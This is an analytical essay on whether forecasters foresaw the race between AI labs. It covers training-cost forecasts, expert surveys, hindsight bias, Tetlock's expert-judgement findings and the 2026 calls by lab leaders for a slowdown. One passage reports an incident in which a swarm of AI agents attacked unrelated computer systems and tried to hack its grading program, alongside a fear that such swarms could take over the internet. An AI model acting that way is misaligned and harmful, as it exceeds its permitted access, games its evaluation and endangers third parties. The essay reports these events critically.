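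The superforecasters were much further off. Epoch AI finds that training costs have been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year. Working back from Grok 4's cost at that rate puts the largest run of 2024 at about $140 million, four times their median forecast. The error may be larger, since OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost an estimated $400 million to train, and much of that training probably took place in 2024. The superforecasters also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024, which implies about $300 million in 2050, a level Grok 4 passed 25 years earlier.

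The forecasters' written reasons are more useful than their numbers for the question of racing. One team mentioned "strong competition between players with deep pockets" as an argument for higher spending. Another participant thought it possible that China and the United States would compete over AI. As arguments for lower spending, people wrote that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that Meta and Google were cutting back, and that some recent spending might have been researchers showing off. So at least one team had considered competition between rich companies before the cut-off date, but the typical forecast gave it little weight.

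The tournament's other experts began with higher forecasts than the superforecasters. After the two groups discussed the question, the superforecasters raised their forecasts only slightly and the experts lowered theirs considerably, according to a reader's comment under a post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, so the discussion moved the experts' forecasts further from what happened.

Cotra's confidence in her own forecast varied. In August 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely. In her 2023 post she again expected one, and criticised experts and superforecasters for badly underestimating future spending. A claim that she "always" expected it would leave out her doubts in 2022.

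### What spending leaves out

Cotra's forecast did not depend on a race between labs. She argued that the cost of the largest training run would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion, and that this growth fitted both the recent trend and the resources of companies like Google. A company without rivals could have followed the same path if it had enough money and believed that larger models would be useful.

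Spending doesn't show a clear change after 2022 either. The trend that Cotra saw in 2020, a doubling every six months, amounts to fourfold growth a year, slightly faster than the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch reports. These figures don't show that competition after ChatGPT made labs spend faster. Competition may instead have kept up a pace that would otherwise have slowed, as many of the superforecasters expected, but we can't know that without a comparison with a world without the race.

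Labs can also race without spending much. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Someone who looked only at training costs would miss most of what critics object to in the labs' conduct, such as shortening safety tests, which saves money, and withdrawing promises, which costs nothing.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimated that staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several frontier models, hardware 47 to 67 per cent and energy the rest. Its breakdown of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024 separated the final runs from the experiments that prepare for them. A lab in a hurry might run more experiments at once without making its final run larger.

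A forecast that gets spending right can still get other things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, finds that she was fairly close on how fast spending would grow. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the review puts the actual improvement at about 200 per cent.

### What surveys asked the experts

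Katja Grace, who later wrote an essay doubting that labs were in an arms race, surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. She asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and beating the best Angry Birds players. None of the milestones were about how companies would behave.

The answers still show how a group can look far-sighted by accident. When Alexander graded the survey in 2023, the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and had predicted the right year for the school essay. Grace asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and this time nine milestones arrived sooner than the researchers expected and none arrived later. Some had already happened. For example, the panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019.

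Alexander suspects that many researchers chose a number of years based on how hard a task sounded. Between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years, about half the time that had passed. The 2016 panel's guesses happened to fall near the right dates, but the 2022 panel's did not. Somebody can argue that experts saw the AI boom coming by citing only the 2016 survey, or that nobody did by citing only the 2022 survey.

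Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a median of 2061 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2138 for when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace might have found a similar gap if she had asked whether labs would "race" and, separately, whether they would "cut safety work because of competitors".

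Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett's 2021 survey seems more relevant, because they asked people who study the risks of AI which catastrophe scenarios seemed most likely. But respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among the scenarios, so their answers don't show how likely they considered any scenario without that assumption.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a respondent gives a race a 5 per cent chance, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 per cent if there is a race and 1 per cent if there is not. The chance that a race and a catastrophe both happen is 2 per cent, and the chance that a catastrophe happens with no race is 0.95 per cent. If the respondent assumes a catastrophe has occurred, the probability that a race preceded it is about 68 per cent. A critic who sees only that figure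 might conclude that the respondent had expected a race, although the respondent had given it a 5 per cent chance.

### One per cent, five per cent or 2.3 per cent?

People also misremember numerical forecasts, including those of their opponents. In his 2025 thread, Yudkowsky criticised forecasters who had supposedly given a 1 per cent chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

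Another participant asked where the number came from. He had assumed Yudkowsky meant the 2022 tournament, but the tournament report gave 2025 as the superforecasters' 5th percentile for this event. He concluded that they had given it at least a 5 per cent chance of happening by then.

The organisers later published their own figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives a probability of 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts on AI. The organisers had all the individual answers, so 2.3 per cent is the figure to use if Yudkowsky did mean the superforecasters in this tournament. They do not explain why it is lower than 5 per cent, but they may have combined the answers differently or treated "2025" as a different point in the year.

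The remembered figure made the superforecasters look worse than they were, and the correction made them look better. At fair odds, someone who bet a dollar on a gold medal would have won $99 at 1 per cent, about $42 at 2.3 per cent and $19 at 5 per cent. All three are poor forecasts of something that happened, so the correction does little to improve the superforecasters' record. Yudkowsky himself had given a gold medal a 16 per cent chance, according to the thread, and the researcher Paul Christiano had given it 8 per cent. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than the superforecasters', but he also thought a gold medal was unlikely.

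### Predictions that somebody graded

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, according to State of AI Report (2026). The success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partly right predictions count as half. The editors grade their own predictions, but they publish their reasons and say they never change the original wording.

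Of these predictions, 39 come from editions published before ChatGPT's release. Two from October 2022 are relevant to the later race. One was that a large technology company would invest more than $1 billion in a company working on AGI or open-source AI. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023. The forecast was specific and could have failed, and it correctly predicted an important step in the competition between the labs, but it did not cover their safety work.

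The other prediction was that investors would put more than $100 million into organisations dedicated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* counts this as a hit because Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023 and said the money would support safety research. Anthropic was also building models to compete with OpenAI's, so the same investment could be evidence that the race was heating up. The grade depends on which part of Anthropic's work the grader considers.

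None of the successes the editors highlight is about shorter safety tests, hurried releases or broken promises. In an analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions, their predictions about industry, a category that includes company behaviour, scored highest, at 75 per cent, with partial successes counted as half. Their predictions about investment scored only 38 per cent. These figures are based on only ten industry predictions and four investment predictions.

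The editors most often erred by predicting events too early. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They graded this a miss and later wrote that spending had since passed that amount. Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 include no run that expensive, so the editors may be counting more than the final run. Even a prediction with a dollar figure is open to dispute if it doesn't define training costs.

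*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, appeared in April 2025, too late to count as foresight of the race that followed ChatGPT, though it can count for later events. An independent tracker splits it into 53 predictions, of which 14 were rated as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The overall score depends on which ratings are counted. The tracker's maker adds the first three groups together and reports 51 per cent. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26 per cent, and leaving out the nine untestable ones raises the maker's figure to 61 per cent.

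In the tracker's ratings, predictions about safety, security and government had done better than those about what AI could do, many of which were behind schedule. These ratings involve judgement, since the tracker's maker had to extract the predictions from a story and decide what "on track" means for each. One of the scenario's contributors said they had never presented it as a confident forecast of AGI in 2027.

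The AI Digest survey contains a rare hint of what people expected labs to do in 2025. Some respondents forecast low scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, because they thought labs would avoid reporting results that might attract scrutiny. The typical forecast was 62 per cent, and the reported result was 82 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that these respondents overestimated the labs' reluctance to report such results. They made this mistake even though they belonged to a group that mostly expected human-level AI soon and feared the consequences.

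### Whose probability is it?

A market price or a median forecast describes a group at one moment. Suppose the group forecast on a site in 2021 was a 60 per cent chance of a race. Every user might have said 60 per cent, or half might have said 90 and the other half 30. After the race began, users who had said 30 could truthfully say "we had it at 60 per cent", although they had thought it unlikely.

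People who cite a group's forecast as their own usually look more accurate than they were, because combining many forecasts cancels out some of the individual errors. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's.

The date of a forecast also matters. The chance that OpenAI would help a rival under its Charter before 2026 was 12 per cent on one copy of the Metaculus page and 1 per cent on another. The page by jleibowich and will_aldred shows that the second copy dates from around November 2025, when only a few weeks remained. Forecasters needed no insight into OpenAI to give a low probability at that stage. Someone trying to show that forecasters had never trusted the company could quote the 1 per cent and leave out the date.

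Prices in small markets can depend on one or two people. The market on cooperation between labs had 19 traders and used play money, so a single enthusiast might have accounted for much of its 62 per cent. A market with thousands of traders and real money would be harder to move, but none on the labs' conduct is known from before the cut-off date.

A bet identifies the person who made it. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. This public, dated commitment shows that Yudkowsky was willing to stake something on an early catastrophe. It contains no forecast of how the labs would behave before then, since a single careless company could also cause a catastrophe.

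Investments can also serve as personal records. One participant in Yudkowsky's thread said that advisers to Open Philanthropy had earned unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. The advisers' account statements would show what they bought and when. But a gain on chipmaker shares wouldn't show that an investor foresaw a race, because the shares would have risen just as much if one lab had been far ahead of the rest and the same number of chips had been sold to it.

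## Which mistakes can "we always expected it" hide?

A person can correctly forecast a race between AI developers and be wrong about almost everything else. Suppose a writer predicted in 2012 that two governments would race to build AI in secret, each planning to switch its system on only when it was finished, while voters paid no attention. In 2026 the writer says, "I always expected a race," and friends confirm that the old essay predicted one. Nobody asks about the governments, the secrecy or the voters, so the writer has no occasion to give those ideas up and relies on them again for the next prediction, perhaps that the US government is about to take over the labs.

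Each of those ideas is a model error, a mistaken assumption about how the world works. The writer can still hold it after a correct forecast, because the forecast was just as likely to come true without it. Suppose the writer gave a 70 per cent chance to "governments will be the main racers" and 30 per cent to "companies will be", and thought some kind of race equally likely in both cases. Learning only that a race happened should not change those probabilities. Learning who started it can. If companies had a 10 per cent chance of starting the race under the first view and a 90 per cent chance under the second, learning that they started it should cut the 70 per cent to about 21.

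### Governments as the racers

Shulman and Armstrong in 2011 and Tomasik in 2013 mainly had governments in mind, and in 2017 Greg Brockman still expected OpenAI to end up as a government project. But Miller had mentioned corporations as well as nations, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote about companies in 2019. After 2022, the labs that hurried were companies, most of them American.

The remedy for a race depends on whether it is between companies or states. A government can impose rules on companies within its borders, but no authority can impose them on two rival states. Someone who in 2015 pictured a race between states would have studied arms-control treaties and neglected the law on agreements between competing firms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats the two problems as separate steps of a plan to slow AI down. In one step, companies in democratic countries agree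 on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, which Amodei expects to be legally difficult without government support. In the other, democratic governments negotiate with authoritarian ones, and the hard part is checking that everyone complies.

States may still decide how the race ends. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. If the lead is nine months, a twelve-month delay would put Chinese projects in front. The cadets and staff at West Point told David Chalmers much the same in 2010, though they were talking about a government's choices and Amodei runs a company. So the early writers may have been wrong about who would race first but right about what would make the race hard to stop. They can fairly claim credit for the second point if they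 made it at the time, as Chalmers did.

### Closed until finished

People who debated whether an AI could escape from its "box" assumed that its makers would put it in one. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the first AI to pass some threshold might determine everyone's future, a scenario that hardly allowed for years in which companies sold imperfect chatbots to the public. Kaj Sotala expected companies to deploy AI step by step, which was closer to what happened.

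A commenter on *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor's 2024 post, suggested a reason for the mistake. People around Yudkowsky's institute had concentrated on the last AI, which the mathematician I. J. Good called the last invention humanity need ever make, and paid less attention to the mediocre systems that would come first and sell because they were cheap. The commenter compared AI art to machine-made shirts, which are worse than tailored ones but so much cheaper that they are everywhere.

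Gloor thinks that if people had foreseen gradual commercial release, they could have started earlier on industry-wide safety tests that trigger a slowdown when a model fails, instead of leaving each company to handle testing in its own way. Someone who remembers only that they expected a race has no reason to notice the delay.

Correcting for hindsight bias can also go too far, by dismissing early concerns that still matter. Gloor wrote of the "possible irrelevance" of boxing, or confining an AI, since companies had connected their models to the internet anyway. Two years later, Amodei cited an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face as one of his reasons for slowing down. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the program that was grading it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take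 over the entire internet. What an AI can reach is therefore an open question again, although the early writers imagined it would arise before anyone outside the laboratory had seen such a system, and it arose after millions of people had used one.

### Founders who would hold back

OpenAI's Charter, Brockman's email about not destroying the world in a race, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant rested on the hope that people who understood the danger would be a restraining influence. Anthropic's founders had a similar hope for their own company, though Ruben Bloom remembers doubting it.

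Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race". It was preparing to go public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Anyone who had expected safety-minded founders to stay out of the race was wrong about Anthropic. It is harder to establish whether those founders have restrained the other labs, because a company can speed up a race and make it more careful at the same time.

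*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic's "race to the top" works in practice. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the field.

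Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting trick but sees a flaw in it. Applicants know that Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, so they may cite a practice to please the company, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about that practice. His larger objection is that Anthropic induces others to race towards both superintelligence and better conduct, which isn't worthwhile if the best conduct on offer is far from adequate. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company in second place can still set an example.

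Amodei's claim that the industry is safer than it would be without Anthropic requires a comparison with a world nobody can observe. His account of recruitment is evidence that rivals take an interest, but it doesn't show how much they changed. Dated records could also help here if they showed when a rival adopted a practice and what reason its managers gave. Without that work, a donor who says "we always expected a race" could fund the next careful lab on the same theory as the last one and never ask whether the theory had proved correct.

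### A world in which nobody responds

Gloor's list of surprises began with the coronavirus pandemic. He overestimated how much worse countries without lockdowns would do than countries with them. When hospitals filled up and people knew somebody who was ill, they stayed at home without orders. He thinks he made the same mistake about AI when he did not foresee that a product like ChatGPT would alarm people who had never thought about the subject, and so make strong policies much easier to propose.

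He calls such forecasts "incongruent". The forecaster gets a narrow quantity roughly right, such as the number of infections or the ability of AI models, but assumes everything else will stay the same. The forecast then implies a world where everyone knows a patient but the restaurants are full, or where a machine can hold a conversation on any topic but only those who were already worried take notice.

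A commenter replied that people often underestimate how strongly others will react to a danger they can see, and called this "sleepwalk bias". It has at least two likely causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how millions of people will try to stop it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, so "there will be a disaster unless somebody acts" becomes "there will be a disaster". Engineers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, for example, and the predicted chaos did not come. But people have also seen some disasters coming and done too little, as with the collapse of major fisheries, so the bias is a reason to adjust a gloomy forecast rather than discard it.

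The correction is harder to apply to AI because racing is itself a response. Google reacted to ChatGPT's release, but in the direction that critics consider dangerous. During the pandemic, more infections led to more caution, which led to fewer infections. A rival's progress makes AI labs hurry, while alarm among voters and officials pushes them toward caution. Someone who knows only that people react cannot tell whether haste or caution will prevail.

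Few early writers stated outright that governments would ignore AI. Shulman and Armstrong left the question open, and Steven Byrnes expected attempts at regulation to fail. Tomasik's friend worried instead that governments would take AI too seriously and start racing. Events have partly supported each side. By September 2026, according to Berkowitz, data centres were unpopular, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House of Representatives to keep it in session so they could act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. That autumn the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

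All this came almost four years after ChatGPT's release. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In the same four years, he wrote, AI had gone from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the big AI companies' software. In November he was still offering "an early outline" of a federal law. Forecasters who expected no alarm were wrong, and those who expected no binding federal limits on the labs for several years were right, but both groups might remember their view as "governments would barely react".

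Gloor acknowledged that his feeling of having missed something obvious might be hindsight bias. He thought a sudden public awakening became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, sometime between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. On that account, a writer could be forgiven for leaving it out in 2011 but not in 2021.

### How experts protect a forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political experts' forecasts and the excuses people made for them, and published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts, who had 12 years of experience on average, divided ten points between three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. A set of notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, reports that they did better than undergraduates but barely beat a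 forecaster who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance.

Tetlock borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, whereas "foxes" combine many small ones and are readier to doubt them. Foxes forecast better and learned more from failure. Tetlock measured this learning by comparing how much people changed their minds with how much they should have under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59 per cent of the required change and hedgehogs 19 per cent. After a correct one, foxes made 60 per cent and hedgehogs 80 per cent, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*.

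Suppose somebody is 80 per cent sure that competition explains everything the labs do. They forecast that there will be a race and that governments will run it. Each forecast has an 80 per cent chance of success if they are right about competition and a 20 per cent chance if they are wrong. The first succeeds and the second fails. The two results cancel out, so they should still be 80 per cent sure. Someone who revises as Tetlock's foxes did would end at about 75 per cent. A hedgehog would rise to 91 per cent after the success and drop only to 88 after the failure, becoming more confident on evidence that was neutral.

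Tetlock found that experts defended failed forecasts in seven ways, which LeCompte's review lists. The table applies these defenses to assumptions about the AI race, using statements invented for this report.

| Defence | Applied to the AI race | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test was unfair | "I meant that states would race once they understood AI, and they didn't yet" | The old text states that condition |
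| An outside shock interfered | "Labs would have kept their models private if one chatbot hadn't become a craze" | The shock was of a kind the theory did not claim to cover |
| It almost happened | "Google very nearly kept its chatbots to itself" | Records of a close decision |
| Only the timing was wrong | "Governments will take over the labs yet" | A latest date, given in advance |
| Nobody can predict such things | "No one could have known how the public would react" | The author was equally modest beforehand |
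| It was the right mistake | "It was safer to assume that governments would do nothing" | An estimate of what the mistake cost |
| It was bad luck | "A careful lab happened to fall behind" | A good record on many other forecasts |

Any of these defences can be true. A forecast with a 70 per cent chance of success fails three times in ten even if the theory behind it is sound. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences mostly after failures and did not let their opponents use them. Giving partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they caught up with the foxes only if he made the credit implausibly large.

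Someone who predicted that governments would take over the race may say that it will still happen later. If we accept that defence, we should also accept it from someone who expected the labs to cooperate. Then neither forecast can fail or earn credit.

"The right mistake" is more respectable than the others. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his book, Tetlock describes how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used it. When nobody found weapons of mass destruction, they argued that it had been prudent to overestimate Saddam Hussein, given what was known. Analysts can be reasonable and still be wrong. The political scientist Robert Jervis reached that conclusion about the US intelligence agencies, according to a passage from Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* that Econlib reproduces. But Jervis also found errors that the agencies could have corrected.

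Someone could sensibly prepare for an AI race without expecting one. Suppose that being unprepared for a race would do ten times as much harm as preparing for one that never comes. Preparing then makes sense at any probability above about 9 per cent, so someone who thought a race 15 per cent likely was right to prepare. A wrong forecast may also have done harm. For example, a person who assumed that governments would do nothing, and so never drafted a law for them to pass, had little to offer when legislators asked for proposals.

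Experts in the study remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they were and their rivals' as less accurate. Hedgehogs overestimated their own past accuracy more than foxes did. Journalists also preferred hedgehogs, who are decisive and quotable, and the most prominent forecasters tended to be the most overconfident. So the retrospective claims about AI that reach a wide audience probably come disproportionately from people with one big idea. One such idea, that incentives govern what companies do, may still be right.

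When Tetlock had experts imagine scenarios, they came to think each one more likely, until the probabilities they gave to rival outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The foxes were the most susceptible, and limited evidence suggested that their accuracy suffered. This complicates Gloor's guess that writing detailed scenarios would help forecasters notice what they had overlooked. Scenarios may still be a good way to find missing questions, such as how voters will respond to a talking machine, as long as forecasters don't judge how likely a scenario is by how vivid it is.

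### Nine hours in September

Anyone with a theory of racing should have had an opinion in advance about whether people in the industry would speak out, as some did in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

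A few days later, on Saturday 12 September, the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and OpenAI indicated that it would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis called the direction correct.

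In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, no team can wait or sign an agreement, so a joint slowdown cannot occur. But fierce rivals end up worse off than if all had stayed safe, so they have a reason to want a joint slowdown. A racer who understands this will ask for a rule that binds everybody and keep racing until there is one. The statements of 12 September fit that behaviour well. They are evidence against the view that the labs' leaders would never ask for limits, but not against the view that no lab slows down alone.

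Katja Grace's games from December 2022 come closer, because in them the danger can change the players' choices. Amodei says his estimate of the danger had risen because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and because of the swarm of agents. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. A theory in which the labs' leaders have fixed beliefs about the risk rules out such a change of mind, whether or not his account is complete.

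The obvious reply is that calling for a slowdown doesn't commit the labs to one. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he again called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Karpf points out that Amodei was winning when he asked for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That same evening David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their calls for a slowdown were either an election-season stunt or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

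Sacks's challenge tests a lab's sincerity better than its statements do. A lab that wanted to slow down might have endorsed Amodei's essay with a probability of 0.9, and one that only wanted to look responsible with a probability of 0.6, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. For holding back its next model for three months while a rival went ahead, the probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.02, a ratio of 15. These numbers are guesses, but a lab gives up far more by holding back a model than by endorsing an essay. Refusing the challenge does not by itself show bad faith, since even a sincere lab might judge that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to a less careful one.

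Anthropic has taken one step that lies between the two. Without waiting for others, it committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and by November it had begun to do so. The evaluators can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises, which makes a later broken promise more embarrassing but does not slow training.

Anyone who believes in December 2026 that competition will defeat these calls can still record a prediction, for example that before the end of 2027 no leading lab will delay a more capable model by 90 days for safety reasons unless a law requires it or its main rivals do the same. The prediction needs to specify whether it means a delay in training or in release, because Anthropic's handling of Mythos is already a precedent for delaying a release, and a delay in training would be a much stronger sign of restraint.

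### When the headline was enough

There is a good case against this fault-finding. Somebody deciding in 2016 whether to study AI safety, or whether a government should hire people who could test AI models, needed to know that developers would probably be in a hurry. Whether the developers were companies or armies made little difference. Advice to expect haste was good advice, and it would be pedantic to criticize the adviser for picturing the wrong kind of developer.

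Even good forecasters would usually fail a test that required them to get every detail right. A forecaster with a 70 per cent chance of being right on each of four independent assumptions has only a 24 per cent chance of being right on all of them. With ten assumptions at 80 per cent each, the chance is 11 per cent. Such a test would favour vague forecasts, so people who described a race between governments would do worse than those who only mentioned competition.

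A fairer method is to start with a decision and ask which assumptions it depended on. Someone judging whether voluntary promises would last mainly needed to know that competition would put them under pressure, and the early warnings were right about that. Someone choosing between a treaty and a domestic law needed to know who would be racing. For anyone considering joining or funding a careful new lab, the decision depended almost entirely on whether its founders would end up in the race themselves.

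The same person can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. Suppose a writer predicted in 2013 that rivals would trade safety for speed, which was right, and that governments would take over AI development from companies, which was wrong. Their record is a reason to listen when they doubt a lab's latest safety pledge, but it gives them no special authority when they predict that governments are about to take over the labs.
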